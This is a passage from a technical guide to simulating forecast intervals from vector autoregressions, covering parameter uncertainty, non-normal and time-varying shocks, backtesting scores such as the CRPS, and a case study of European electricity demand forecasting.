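A Bayesian forecaster treats the coefficients and the covariance matrix as random, with a posterior distribution that combines the data with prior beliefs. The forecaster draws a new set of parameters from this posterior for every path and doesn't need to generate artificial samples. The draws are simple for a VAR with normal shocks and a standard prior that carries almost no information. Let S = ÛÛ′ be the sum of the outer products of the residuals, and let d = T − Kp − 1.

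1. Draw d independent normal vectors with mean zero and covariance matrix S⁻¹. Multiply each by its own transpose, add up the resulting K by K matrices and invert the sum. This is the draw of the shock covariance, Σ⁽ˢ⁾.
2. Fill a matrix W, with K rows and Kp + 1 columns, with independent standard normal numbers. The draw of the coefficients is the least squares estimate plus LWR′, where LL′ = Σ⁽ˢ⁾ and RR′ = (ZZ′)⁻¹.
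3. Draw normal shocks with covariance Σ⁽ˢ⁾ for all future dates, and run the model forward from the latest data with the coefficients from step 2.
4. Repeat for the next path.

If the long-run weights β of a VECM are known from theory, the same steps work for its other coefficients, because β′y(t−1) is then an observed variable. If β must also be estimated, the bootstrap is usually simpler.

The coefficients must stay the same along each simulated path. In the random walk with drift, one draw of ν per path gives the correct variance, hσ²(1 + h/T). A new draw at every step would give hσ²(1 + 1/T), because independent drift errors partly cancel over the path, as the shocks do. With 80 observations and a horizon of 40 quarters, redrawing at every step would add 1.25% to the variance, when the correct addition is 50%. Multiplying Σ̂ by the one-step factor and then simulating as before also wrongly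 treats the coefficient errors as independent across steps.

These draws also vary the size of the shocks, which the bootstrap of Fresoli and colleagues does not, since it always takes future shocks from the original residuals. But with an uninformative prior the draws centre on the least squares estimates, so they don't correct the bias. Some draws may also be explosive. If the estimated coefficient is 0.95 and its standard error is 0.03, about 5% of the draws exceed 1, and their paths can dominate the tails at long horizons. Discarding these draws is reasonable if explosive growth is impossible, but it makes the remaining paths more mean-reverting on average.

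A more informative prior can help with both problems. For data in levels, a common choice pulls each series towards a random walk and the coefficients on other series towards zero, which narrows the spread of the draws. Aptech's *bvarForecast*, a function for the GAUSS software, simulates one path per posterior draw in this way. Its documentation suggests tightening the prior if the bands are too wide. This is sound advice when the width comes from too many poorly estimated coefficients. But a tight prior can make the bands as narrow as the user likes, so its tightness should depend on past forecasts, not on how the chart looks. The function's default is a 68% band, which is about half as wide as a 95% band.

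Bayesian simulation can also include uncertainty about the starting point. Statistical agencies publish some series later than others, so the latest row of data is often incomplete. Pfarrhofer (2020), in *Forecasts with Bayesian vector autoregressions under real time conditions*, draws the missing values from their distribution given the published ones, and draws the coefficients given the completed data. Each simulated path therefore uses its own draw of the missing values and the coefficients.

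### The effect on event probabilities

Coefficient error changes the probabilities of rare events most, proportionally. If the plug-in simulation gives a 1% chance to an event far from the point forecast, the West German one-step factor of 1.10 raises that chance to 1.3%, and the factor of 1.48 for the eight-lag model raises it to 2.8%. An event with a 50% chance would stay at 50%, as long as the coefficient error is symmetric.

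In Fair's simulations of the US economy, varying the coefficients as well as the shocks raised the probability of a recession from 27.5% to 32.1%. This difference is larger than the simulation error from 1,000 paths, though it may not matter much to the decision-maker.

Garratt and colleagues used a small cointegrated VAR to estimate probabilities for UK inflation and recession. They argue that probabilities of events convey uncertainty more directly than confidence intervals, and they evaluated such probabilities on forecasts made repeatedly from the first quarter of 1999 to the first quarter of 2001. They also checked whether the results depended on the estimated parameters or on the choice of model, using a form of Bayesian model averaging, which takes a weighted average of the models' probabilities. For example, if two equally weighted models put the chance of a recession at 10% and 20%,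 the average is 15%, and varying the coefficients within one model could not reveal that the two disagree.

### What the software leaves out

In statsmodels, the *forecast_interval* function for a VAR gives only plug-in intervals. For the corrected intervals, the forecaster can call the fitted model's *forecast_cov* method with *method="auto"*. This returns Σŷ(h) for each horizon, and the square roots of its diagonal entries are the standard errors needed to build the intervals.

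The option works for a VAR with a constant and no trend or outside variables. For a model with a linear trend or no constant, the function returns the uncorrected matrices without an error message. When it does add Ω(h)/T, it prints a warning that the covariance takes parameter uncertainty into account, so a missing warning is a sign that the intervals are still too narrow. The VECM intervals in statsmodels also omit coefficient error.

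The function *simulate_var* keeps the coefficients fixed, so its paths also omit coefficient error. Statsmodels has a built-in routine that refits the model to simulated samples, but only for impulse responses, which trace the effect of a single shock over time. To do the same for forecasts, the user has to write a loop that calls *simulate_var* to generate an artificial sample, refits the model to it, and calls *simulate_var* again to generate the future path.

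## When the shocks are not normal or their variance changes

Even when each path has its own coefficients, every shock is still drawn from a normal distribution with the same covariance matrix at all dates. Real shocks can break these assumptions. They may have heavy tails or skew, so that extreme values occur more often than under a normal distribution, sometimes mostly on one side. Their variance may rise and fall over time, as in financial markets, where turbulent weeks tend to follow one another. Or it may change on a regular schedule, as in electricity demand, where errors are larger at some hours than at others.

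### Diagnosing the residuals

The usual normality test uses the skewness s and the kurtosis k of the residuals. A normal distribution has s = 0 and k = 3. For one series, the statistic is

T[s²/6 + (k − 3)²/24]

and under normality it approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. With 100 residuals, a skewness of −0.5 and a kurtosis of 5, it is 20.8, far above the 5% critical value of 6.0. For a VAR, the forecaster first multiplies the residual vectors by L⁻¹ to remove their correlations, then adds up the K statistics. The statsmodels function *test_normality* does this.

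A rejection does not identify the cause, because a changing variance also produces heavy tails. Wang, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *ProbRes*, give the example

x(t) = ε(t)√(1 + 0.5x(t−1)²)

where ε is standard normal. The overall variance of x is 2, but its variance given the last value is 1 + 0.5x(t−1)². Its kurtosis is 9, although every ε is normal. An interval with a constant variance of 2 and nominal coverage of 90% would contain 98% of outcomes after a value of 0, but only 56% after a value of 4.

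To detect such clustering, the forecaster regresses the squared residuals of each series on their own last q values. If the variance is constant, T times the R² of this regression approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with q degrees of freedom. An R² of 0.12 from 100 residuals and four lags gives 12, which is above the 5% critical value of 9.5, so the forecaster rejects constant variance. Clustering can be present even when the residuals themselves are not autocorrelated.

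To capture calendar effects on the variance, it is enough to average the squared residuals separately for each hour, weekday or season. *Scalable Fitting Methods for Multivariate Gaussian Additive Models with Covariate-dependent Covariance Matrices* (2025) fits a model of electricity demand in which the predicted residual variance on a March day peaks at 7 am and 6 pm, when demand rises fastest. On an August day, it has one broad peak around 4 pm.

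Average coverage can hide this problem. Suppose the shocks have a standard deviation of 1 in half the hours and 2 in the other half. A single pooled variance gives 90% intervals that contain 99% of outcomes in the quiet hours and 81% in the volatile ones, which averages to 90%.

It makes sense to model the changing variance first. The forecaster can then divide the residuals by their estimated standard deviations and repeat the normality test to see whether heavy tails remain.

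### Why the horizon matters

When shocks have heavy tails, Gaussian intervals can be too wide at some coverage levels and too narrow at others. If the shocks follow a t distribution with five degrees of freedom, scaled to the same variance as the normal, the correct 90% interval is 5% narrower than the normal one, the 95% interval is about the same, and the 99% interval is 21% wider. The main error is in the probabilities of rare events. One step ahead, a shock of more than three standard deviations is over four times as likely as under a normal distribution.

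At longer horizons the forecast error is a sum of shocks, and a sum of many independent shocks is closer to normal. *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables* (2026) uses this to explain why forecast errors should contain fewer outliers at longer horizons. The argument requires independent shocks, many of which contribute to the error. In a random walk, the excess kurtosis (k − 3) of the h-step error is 1/h of that of a single shock. In a stationary series with one lag and coefficient ρ = 0.5, only the last few shocks contribute much, so at least 60% of the excess kurtosis remains at any horizon. With ρ = 0.9, about 10% remains in the limit.

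When volatility is persistent, the shocks are no longer independent. Suppose the shocks to a random walk have a standard deviation of 1 in calm quarters and 3 in turbulent ones, and a tenth of quarters are turbulent. The table gives the probability of a forecast error larger than three times its own standard deviation.

| Quarters ahead | Normal shocks, constant variance | Turbulent quarters occur independently | Calm or turbulence lasts for the whole horizon |
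|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 0.4% | 1.8% |

When turbulence lasts, the near-term shocks are all large, so adding them up does not make the forecast error more normal. If a spell never ended, a constant-variance 90% interval would contain 97% of outcomes in a calm spell and 54% in a turbulent one, at every horizon. Real spells end, so coverage eventually returns toward 90%, but this can take longer than the forecast horizon.

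### Resampled, t and skewed shocks

The simplest replacement for the normal draw is to pick a past date at random and use its whole vector of residuals as the shock. The rest of the simulation stays the same. Using the whole vector preserves the correlations between series, any skew, and any tendency for extremes to occur together. Multiplying the residuals by √(T/(T − Kp − 1)) scales them up to account for the Kp + 1 coefficients estimated in each equation.

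Resampling the residuals requires no assumption about the shape of their distribution, but it cannot produce a shock larger than the largest residual. It also depends heavily on a few observations. With 73 quarters, each quarter has a 1.4% chance of being drawn at each step. If one of them is the second quarter of 2020, about 10% of eight-quarter paths will contain another collapse of that size. Resampling also does not reproduce volatility clusters, because the draws are independent.

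Two studies from 2026 use this kind of VAR as a baseline, and it performs well in both. *From Causal Discovery to Dynamic Causal Inference in Neural Time Series* (Zaytsev, Kuskova and Coppedge, 2026) forecasts democracy indicators for 139 countries over 35 years. Its new neural model was about as accurate as a one-lag VAR with resampled residuals. *Conditional Regime Analog Forecasting with Trajectories* (Vercellino, 2026) simulates three assets whose volatility switches between regimes. The VAR's 90% intervals contained 90.7% of outcomes, and the VAR scored best of six methods on joint extreme losses. These results come from one simulated data set and only 18 forecast dates, so the coverage rate has a standard error of at least four percentage points.

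Shocks from a multivariate t distribution can exceed anything in the sample. For ν degrees of freedom, the forecaster draws the normal vector Lz as before, then one chi-squared number w with ν degrees of freedom, and sets

u = Lz√((ν − 2)/w)

The covariance matrix is still Σ̂ if ν is above 2. With ν = 5, the multiplier is 0.83 on a typical date but at least 1.62 on one date in twenty. Because all the series share the same multiplier on each date, their extreme shocks tend to coincide even when the shocks are uncorrelated. *A Design Concept of Forecasting Software for Normalized Vector Autoregressions* (Shang, Wang and Woźniak, 2026) offers both this version and one with a separate multiplier for each underlying shock. The shared version adds only one parameter, but a short sample contains few extreme dates from which to estimate it. The distribution is also symmetric, so it cannot represent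 skewed shocks.

Adding δ(|x| − 0.80) to a normal shock makes it skewed, where x is standard normal and 0.80 is the mean of |x|. The upper tail is longer if δ is positive, and the lower tail is longer if it is negative. The normal shock's variance must be reduced to keep the total variance unchanged. Ferreira, Mumtaz and Skoblar (2025), in *Stochastic Volatility-in-mean VARs with Time-Varying Skewness*, use shocks of this type, with volatility and skewness that change over time and affect the series themselves. They evaluated forecasts with a version of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) that emphasises the tails. The CRPS compares the whole predictive distribution with the outcome, and lower is better. Compared with a model that had changing volatility but no skewness, scores were 8–18% lower for US prices and 6–16% lower for a credit spread. For output, a different tail score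 improved by 31% one quarter ahead but worsened by 162% two quarters ahead, so adding skewness does not always improve forecasts. Their US data go back to 1875, and few forecasters have samples long enough to estimate changing skewness well.

### Letting the variance change along the path

A GARCH model makes the variance depend on recent shocks:

σ²(t) = ω + αu²(t−1) + βσ²(t−1)

Each simulated path starts from the latest estimated variance. At every step the forecaster multiplies a standardised shock by σ(t), adds the result to the one-step forecast, and uses it to update the variance for the next step. A large shock therefore makes further large shocks on the same path more likely.

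The sum α + β determines how long high variance lasts. If it is 0.95, the gap between the variance and its long-run level shrinks by 5% per step and halves in about 13 steps. If next month's variance is four times its long-run level, it will average 3.3 times that level over the next 12 months, so the 12-month interval for a random walk should be about 1.8 times as wide as the constant-variance interval.

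With several series, a simple approach is to fit a GARCH model to each and keep the correlations between the standardised shocks constant. This adds three parameters per series. Estimating them reliably usually takes several hundred observations, which are available in daily data but rarely in quarterly data. This approach would also miss the rise in correlations that often occurs in a crisis.

In a stochastic volatility model, the variance has its own random shocks, so volatility can rise without a large shock in the previous period. In the version used by Shang and colleagues, the log of the variance follows a one-lag autoregression, and each path draws one random number for the volatility as well as those for the series. Estimating the history of unobserved variances requires Bayesian simulation, which the R packages *bsvars* and *bvars* provide.

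Many models instead let the log variance follow a random walk. If its quarterly changes have a standard deviation of 0.3, the expected variance of a shock grows by 43% over eight quarters and sixfold over 40. *Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions* (2025) found that a VAR with drifting coefficients and volatilities gave distributions that were too wide four to eight quarters ahead, and this growth in variance may be one reason. Versions in which a few common factors drove the changes did better.

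Resampling can also be combined with a model of changing volatility. Wang and colleagues fit a model for the mean, then a second model that predicts the log of the squared residuals from their past values. They divide each residual by its predicted volatility, resample whole vectors of these standardised residuals, and multiply them by the predicted volatility at each step of the path, so the tails come from the data. Their histograms of the standardised residuals for exchange rates and a stock index are still visibly non-normal, so normal draws would have been wrong even after the volatility adjustment.

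The next table compares this method with plain resampling when both use the same linear forecasting model. The interval score resembles the Winkler score. Coverage errors are in percentage points for 90% intervals. In each pair, the first number is for plain resampling.

| Data | CRPS | Interval score | Coverage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated GARCH with heavy tails | 0.834 / 0.831 | 8.5 / 7.4 | 3.4 / 1.9 |
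| Exchange rates | 0.017 / 0.010 | 40.7 / 20.8 | 23.5 / 4.8 |
| Stock index | 0.826 / 0.816 | 5.6 / 5.2 | 1.2 / 3.0 |
| Electricity | 0.057 / 0.054 | 8.0 / 7.6 | 9.6 / 5.5 |

Modelling volatility improved the interval score in all four cases, although the difference on the simulated data is well within the margin of error. The large gain for exchange rates depends partly on the point forecast. When a neural network replaced the linear model, the coverage error was 2.6 points with plain resampling and 1.5 with the volatility model. These experiments treat one series at a time, so they don't test joint forecasts.

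### A covariance matrix for each hour or season

Calendar effects are easier to handle because the forecaster knows the hour and season of every future date. The forecaster can estimate a separate covariance matrix from the residuals for each hour of the day, factor each matrix, and use the matching factor to simulate the shocks for each future hour. *Spatial Weather, Socio-Economic and Political Risks in Probabilistic Load Forecasting* (2024), a version of Zimmermann and Ziel's electricity study, does this with 24 matrices.

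A separate matrix for each hour or season uses only a fraction of the data. A year of hourly data gives 365 residuals per hour, so an estimated variance has a relative standard error of 7%. Splitting 73 quarterly observations into four seasons leaves about 18 for each, and the error rises to 33%. For 24 series, 24 separate matrices have 7,200 distinct entries. Giving each series its own standard deviation for each hour but using one correlation matrix for all hours reduces this to 852. This assumes stable correlations, which may be wrong. In *Scalable Fitting Methods for Multivariate Gaussian Additive Models with Covariate-dependent Covariance Matrices*, the correlation between morning and evening residuals is much weaker on the March day than on the August one. The paper addresses this by letting the whole matrix vary with conditions such as the time of year.

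Some forecasters fit a separate model for each hour of the day. *A portfolio management of a small RES utility* (2022) fits a four-variable VAR with its own covariance matrix for each hour, covering German renewable generation, demand and two electricity prices. Drawing the shocks separately for each hour would treat those at 5 pm and 6 pm as unrelated, so the interval for a daily total would usually be too narrow. Resampling the shocks for all 24 hours from the same past day avoids this.

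### The observations of 2020

The pandemic produced shocks far outside earlier experience. A common rule counts an observation as an outlier if it is more than ten interquartile ranges from the median. *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables* reports that 40 of 126 monthly US series have an outlier by this rule in April 2020 alone.

A single outlier can distort the whole forecast. If 99 residuals have a variance of 1 and one residual is 10, the estimated variance roughly doubles, and every simulated one-step interval becomes 41% wider. The outlier can also change the coefficients, because least squares gives the largest errors the most weight.

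*Large datasets for the Euro Area and its member countries* (2024) lets users either treat real-economy series such as industrial production as missing in 2020 and 2021 and fill the gaps using prices and financial data, or leave the data unchanged. Lenza and Primiceri (2022) instead estimate how much larger the shocks were during the pandemic and give those dates correspondingly less weight. Their method assumes that the relations between the series stayed the same.

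Giving the 2020 observations less weight improves the estimates for ordinary times, but it also removes most of the evidence that shocks that large are possible. A forecaster who needs the probability of a severe recession can fit the coefficients with the reduced weights and then add rare crisis shocks to the simulation. The data contain almost no information about how often these shocks should occur, so the forecaster should report the assumed frequency with the results.

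### How much the alternatives improve forecasts

Shang and colleagues compared 19 Bayesian VARs on ten quarterly US series, with forecasts starting from the end of 2020. The log score is the logarithm of the forecast's probability density at the actual outcome, so higher (less negative) is better. These four models come from the same package and differ only in their shocks.

| Shocks | Log score, 1 quarter | Log score, 4 quarters | Scaled point error, 1 quarter | Scaled point error, 4 quarters |
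|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, constant variance | −15.08 | −18.23 | 1.05 | 1.45 |
| t, constant variance | −14.11 | −17.21 | 0.97 | 1.38 |
| Normal, stochastic volatility | −13.08 | −16.99 | 0.95 | 1.37 |
| t, stochastic volatility | −13.26 | −17.11 | 0.96 | 1.37 |

Stochastic volatility raised the one-quarter log score by 2.0, so the density at the outcome was typically about seven times as high, or 22% higher per series across the ten series. Using t shocks alone achieved about half the gain in log score, but they no longer helped once the variance could change. In all six pairs of stochastic volatility models in the full comparison that differ only in the shock distribution, the t version had the worse one-quarter score.

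Other modelling choices mattered as much. A constant-variance normal VAR from another package, with the tightness of its prior set from the data, had the best four-quarter point forecasts of all 19 models. Its four-quarter log score of −17.80 was also better than those of several stochastic volatility models. Adding a special variance for the pandemic lowered this model's log score at both horizons. The evaluation covers fewer than 20 quarters, all in the unusual years after 2020, so small differences mean little.

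*Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (2026) compares a VAR with constant coefficients and normal shocks of constant variance to one with changing coefficients and stochastic volatility. It uses US output growth, inflation and the federal funds rate over a longer and calmer period, 1991 to 2019. On a joint version of the CRPS, the flexible model was about 15% better one and two quarters ahead, with a 90% confidence band from roughly 5% to 24%. Averaged over eight quarters, the gain was 6.2% and no longer statistically significant. Most of the one-quarter gain came from the interest rate, where forecasts improved by 33%, compared with 5% for output growth. Because the coefficients change as well as the variances, the comparison does not isolate the effect of volatility.

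*Sparse time-varying parameter VECMs with an application to modeling electricity prices* (Hauzenberger, Pfarrhofer and Rossini, 2024) forecasts cointegrated German hourly electricity prices a day ahead. With constant coefficients, adding stochastic volatility lowered the VECM's CRPS by 3%, and t shocks gave no further improvement. The gain varied by hour, and at 6 pm the constant-variance version was 8% better.

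Log scores can depend on very few dates. *Identification Verification for Structural Vector Autoregressions with Sparse Heterogeneous Markov Switching Heteroskedasticity* (2026) lets the variance switch between regimes, and one model's poor score there came from three months (March and April 2020 and March 2021). In *Log predictive density score estimation in the presence of outliers* (2026), a VAR with normal shocks gave the outcome for the third quarter of 1980 such a low density that the simulation could not estimate its log score reliably. The estimate was stable with t shocks.

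### When normal shocks with constant variance are enough

Simulating normal shocks is still reasonable for quarterly or annual data if the squared residuals show no clustering or calendar pattern and the user needs 80% or 90% intervals. It is easiest to justify for persistent series several steps ahead, because independent heavy-tailed shocks largely average out. In a sample of 70 or 80 quarters, a volatility model may add more estimation error than it removes. The method is still a standard benchmark. *MACROCAST*, for example, uses a Bayesian VAR of this kind with 5,000 simulated draws.

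Simulating Gaussian shocks is a poor choice for daily financial data, for hourly data with a strong daily pattern, and for the probability of a rare event one or two steps ahead. In doubtful cases, the forecaster can rerun the simulation with resampled residuals, which takes a few extra lines of code. If the quantity of interest hardly changes, the shape of the shock distribution does not matter for that question. But resampling cannot reveal a changing variance, so the forecaster still needs the test on the squared residuals.

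## Testing the forecasts on past data: electricity demand in 24 countries

Residual tests check a model against the data used to fit it, so they can't show whether the simulated intervals contain later outcomes. To test that, the forecaster produces the forecasts that the model would have given at past dates and compares them with what happened.

### Refitting at successive past dates

1. Choose a past forecast origin with enough earlier data to fit the model.
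2. Repeat every modelling step using only the data available at that date. This includes choosing the lags and the cointegrating rank as well as estimating the coefficients and the covariance matrix.
3. Simulate the paths and save them.
4. For each series and horizon, record where the outcome falls among the simulated values, and score the forecast.
5. Move the origin forward and repeat. Then average the results over the origins, separately for each horizon.

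Mistakes are easiest to make in step 2. If the cointegration rank is chosen using the full sample, every earlier forecast uses later information. Using revised data causes the same problem, because a forecaster in 2008 did not have today's figures for 2007 output. Clark and McCracken note that revisions also change the statistical behaviour of accuracy tests.

The estimation window can have a fixed length and move forward (a rolling window), or keep all earlier data (an expanding window). A rolling window adapts faster if the economy changes but gives less precise estimates if it doesn't. The choice also affects significance tests. According to Clark and McCracken, the usual t-test of whether two estimated models forecast equally well has a theoretical basis for rolling windows but not for expanding ones, although it behaved reasonably with expanding windows in their simulations. When they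 wrote, no such theory existed for VARs with unit roots, so p-values from comparisons that involve a VECM are approximate.

### Coverage and reliability

With M forecast origins, the coverage of an interval at horizon h is

coverage(h) = (1/M) × (number of origins at which the outcome is inside the interval)

A 90% interval should have a coverage of about 90% at every horizon. Coverage alone does not show which end of the interval is wrong. A reliability plot does, because it checks each quantile separately. For each probability q, it shows

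R(q) = (1/M) × (number of origins at which the outcome is at or below the forecast's q-quantile)

For a calibrated forecast, R(q) is close to q. If R(q) is above q for every q, the quantiles are too high and the model overestimates the series. If R(q) is above q for low quantiles and below q for high ones, the intervals are too narrow.

The probability integral transform (PIT) gives the same information. For simulated forecasts, it is roughly the share of simulated values below the outcome. Its values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A histogram with peaks at both ends means the intervals are too narrow, and one with a hump in the middle means they are too wide.

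Averages over a long test period can hide failures in opposite directions. Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026) therefore track the evidence month by month in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*. Their test works like a series of fair bets against the forecast. For one-month forecasts from a calibrated model, the chance that the accumulated winnings ever reach 100 times the initial stake is at most 1%.

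Grob and colleagues applied the test to normal predictive distributions from Bayesian VARs of US, euro area and Swiss inflation, with about 20 series per region. The VARs' intervals were generally too narrow. Most of the evidence against calibration accumulated during the 2008–2009 financial crisis for the United States and during the 2021–2022 inflation surge for the euro area. A conventional test on the full sample did not reject calibration of the one-month forecasts in either region.

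The narrow intervals also worsened the forecasts' scores. The next table gives results for US inflation 12 months ahead, in percentage points. The no-change forecast is a normal distribution centred on the latest inflation rate.

| Model | Root mean squared error | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| No-change forecast | 1.86 | 1.02 |
| Autoregression in changes | 1.87 | 1.01 |
| Bayesian VAR (Normal–Wishart prior) | 1.92 | 1.10 |

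The VAR's point forecasts were 3% worse than the no-change forecast, but its predictive distributions were 8% worse.

### The CRPS and the energy score

The CRPS rewards a forecast for being both close to the outcome and no wider than necessary. For N simulated values x₁, …, x_N and the outcome y, it is

CRPS = (1/N) Σᵢ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2N²)) Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

The first term is the average distance between the simulated values and the outcome. The second is half the average distance between two simulated values. If the simulated values are 1, 2 and 4 and the outcome is 3, the first term is 4/3 and the second is 2/3, so the CRPS is 4/3 − 2/3 = 2/3. If all the simulated values are equal, the CRPS is the absolute error of a point forecast of that value. The CRPS has the same units as the series.

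The formula is equivalent to the integral that Zimmermann and Ziel use as their definition. That integral is taken over the squared gap between the cumulative predictive distribution and a step from 0 to 1 at the outcome. Replacing N² with N(N − 1) in the formula removes a small upward bias, about 0.5% for a calibrated forecast with 200 paths.

A low CRPS does not guarantee good intervals. The following figures assume that the outcome and the forecast are both normal, with the same mean but possibly different standard deviations.

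| Forecast standard deviation, relative to the true one | Coverage of the 90% interval | Increase in the average CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 59% | 8% |
| 0.80 | 81% | 1.1% |
| 1.00 | 90% | 0 |
| 1.25 | 96% | 1.4% |
| 2.00 | 99.9% | 16% |

When intervals are a fifth too narrow, almost twice as many outcomes fall outside them as should, but the CRPS rises by only about 1%. Coverage is therefore worth reporting alongside the CRPS.

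The energy score extends the CRPS to joint forecasts. Each xᵢ is now a vector with the simulated values of all the series on path i, and y is the vector of outcomes:

energy score = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − y‖ − (1/(2N²)) Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

The double bars denote ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences. The vector can also contain several horizons, so the score can evaluate whole paths. The forecaster should first divide each series by its typical size, because otherwise the largest series dominates the score.

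The energy score is not very sensitive to wrong correlations. For example, the shocks to the two wheat prices each have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. A forecast that treats them as independent has an average energy score only 3% worse than the correct forecast's, but its CRPS for the gap between the prices is 23% worse. If a decision depends on a gap, a total or some other combination, the forecaster should compute that combination on every path and score it directly.

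### Why overlapping forecasts carry less information

Year-ahead forecasts made one month apart have correlated errors. For a random walk, two such forecasts share 11 of their 12 monthly shocks, so their errors have a correlation of 0.92. For forecasts made k months apart, the correlation is 1 − k/12, which reaches zero at 12 months.

Suppose a forecaster tests a 90% interval from 50 consecutive monthly origins. If the outcomes were independent, the coverage rate would have a standard error of 4 percentage points. For 12-month-ahead forecasts of a random walk, the standard error is about 10 points, as if there were about nine independent forecasts. Coverage of 75% would then be weak evidence against the model.

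The overlap also affects comparisons between models. The Diebold–Mariano test divides the average difference between two models' scores by its standard error. That standard error has to include the covariances between overlapping forecasts, or too many differences will appear significant.

Grob and colleagues deal with the overlap by splitting the h-step forecasts into h sequences, each containing every h-th forecast, then testing each sequence and averaging the evidence. For 12-month forecasts in the euro area, this leaves about 14 forecasts per sequence. Forecasting more often helps somewhat, because it shows whether a result depends on the starting month, but it can't replace a longer test period.

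### Recalibrating from past errors

If past intervals were too narrow, the forecaster can use past errors to correct future intervals. Knüppel (2014), in *Forecast-error-based estimation of forecast uncertainty when the horizon is increased*, notes that many central banks base their measures of uncertainty on past forecast errors and seldom on a model. One reason, according to the economist Kenneth Wallis, is that a model's intervals don't account for uncertainty about the choice of model or for adjustments forecasters make by judgement.

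The simplest estimate of the h-step error variance is the average of the squared h-step errors. A simulation can use it by stretching each path around the point forecast:

x*(h) = ŷ(h) + c(h)[x(h) − ŷ(h)]

The factor c(h) is the root mean squared past error at horizon h divided by the simulated standard deviation. If the root mean squared error was 3 and the simulated standard deviation was 2.5, c(h) is 1.2. The squared errors include any persistent bias, so the stretched interval allows for bias without removing it.

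Stretching keeps the correlations between series and horizons, but using different factors for different series can distort a stable relation between them. In the fuel example, multiplying only the retail price's deviations by 1.2 raises the 50-week error variance of the gap between the two prices from 2.67 to 4.9. It is safer to use one factor for all the series that share a stable relation.

There may be very few past errors at long horizons. The Bank of England, for example, extended its forecasts from 8 to 12 quarters in 2004, so it initially had no errors for the new horizons. Knüppel's solution uses the fact that forecasts for the same date share their most recent shocks. With many one-step errors and a single two-step error, the estimate is

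two-step variance = average squared one-step error + (latest squared two-step error − latest squared one-step error)

where the two latest errors are for the same date. Suppose that squared one-step errors average 1, but a large shock made the latest one 4 and the two-step error for that date 5. The simple average of squared two-step errors, which has only one observation, is 5. Knüppel's estimate is 1 + (5 − 4) = 2, because most of the two-step error came from the unusual shock.

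The estimate can also be negative. If the latest squared two-step error had been 2, the result would be −1. Knüppel suggests replacing negative values with zero, which biases the estimate upward but makes it more accurate on average. In the paper's simulations, the method worked better than the simple average. It also gave more plausible estimates for the Bank of England and the US Federal Reserve's policy committee.

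Neither method works well with a short test period. For 12-month forecasts of a random walk from 50 monthly origins, the average squared error has a relative standard error of about 55%. The factor c(h) would then be uncertain by more than a quarter, so a modest correction could easily make the intervals worse. The forecaster should also test the corrected intervals on dates after those used to calculate the factors.

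### How the electricity model works

Zimmermann and Ziel's study of electricity demand in 24 European countries combines most of these ideas. Their model uses a VAR and a VECM for one part and normal shocks for all the random parts. The study appeared in *Energy Economics* as *Probabilistic load forecasting in Europe* (Zimmermann and Ziel, 2026), but the numbers below come from the December 2024 preprint.

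For each country, the model adds up five parts:

demand = constant + calendar effects + temperature effects + effect of the socio-economic and political state + short-term remainder

The model is a generalized additive model (GAM), which describes the calendar, temperature and state effects with smooth curves. The calendar is known in advance, but the model has to simulate the other three inputs.

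| Part | Forecasting model | Data | Covariance of the normal shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Seasonal pattern and climate trend, then an autoregression for each country with lags of up to 4 weeks | Hourly, about 20 years | A separate 24 by 24 matrix for each hour of the day |
| Socio-economic and political state | VAR, VECM or exponential smoothing for all countries together | Weekly, 4 years | One constant 24 by 24 matrix |
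| Short-term remainder | An autoregression for each country with lags of up to 8 weeks | Hourly, 4 years | A separate 24 by 24 matrix for each hour of the day |

The hourly models forecast each country from its own past, so the links between countries come entirely from the shocks. A cold spell that affects both France and Belgium appears as correlated temperature shocks. Zimmermann and Ziel draw the shocks to the three parts independently, because they found little correlation in the data between shocks to different parts.

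The state represents slow changes in demand that weather and the calendar don't explain. To estimate it, Zimmermann and Ziel first fit demand to calendar and temperature effects only. They then average the residuals between 8:00 and 19:00 on working days, which gives one value per country per week. The model therefore needs no forecasts of output or energy prices.

In a later presentation, *Spatial Weather, Socio-Economic and Political Risks in Mid-Term Forecasting of Hourly Electricity*, Zimmermann and Ziel (2025) test whether this leftover has an economic meaning by comparing Germany's state with outside indicators. From 2015 to 2019, the state rose with output and fell as unemployment rose, as expected. From 2019 to 2023, its correlation with energy prices turned negative, which fits a period when high prices reduced demand.

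Three models compete to forecast the state:

- **The VAR(2)** assumes that every country's state is stationary, so each forecast returns to zero, the state's average level.
- **The VECM** has one lagged change and rank 23, so a single common trend drives the long-run movements of all 24 states.
- **The exponential-smoothing model** gives every country its own unit root. Each week, a country's level moves by a fraction α of its latest forecast error, and α is the same for all countries.

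The VECM differs from the VAR only in requiring one eigenvalue of the companion matrix to equal 1. The VAR has 1,152 lag coefficients, and this restriction leaves the VECM with 1,151 free parameters.

Zimmermann and Ziel chose the rank by comparing in-sample errors rather than using a formal unit-root test. The errors fell as the rank rose and were lowest at 23. That result is weak evidence for exactly one common trend, because a higher rank adds free parameters, which improve the fit even when the extra relations are not real. The comparison with the VAR on later data is more informative.

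### Results of the test

The test uses 50 forecast origins, one at the start of each month from January 2019 to February 2023. At each origin, Zimmermann and Ziel refit the models to the previous four years of demand data and simulate 200 hourly paths for the next 52 weeks. The forecasts therefore cover the pandemic and the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

The two benchmarks are a seasonal random walk, which starts from demand a year earlier, and a neural network with one hidden layer, which uses the calendar and simulated temperatures. The table gives the CRPS in gigawatts (GW), averaged over all origins and all hours of the year ahead.

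| Country | VECM | VAR | Smoothing | Neural network | Seasonal random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 2.75 | 2.71 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 5.05 |
| Germany | 1.81 | 1.79 | 1.70 | 2.04 | 2.42 |
| Italy | 1.47 | 1.52 | 1.79 | 1.60 | 1.86 |
| Spain | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.19 | 1.25 |
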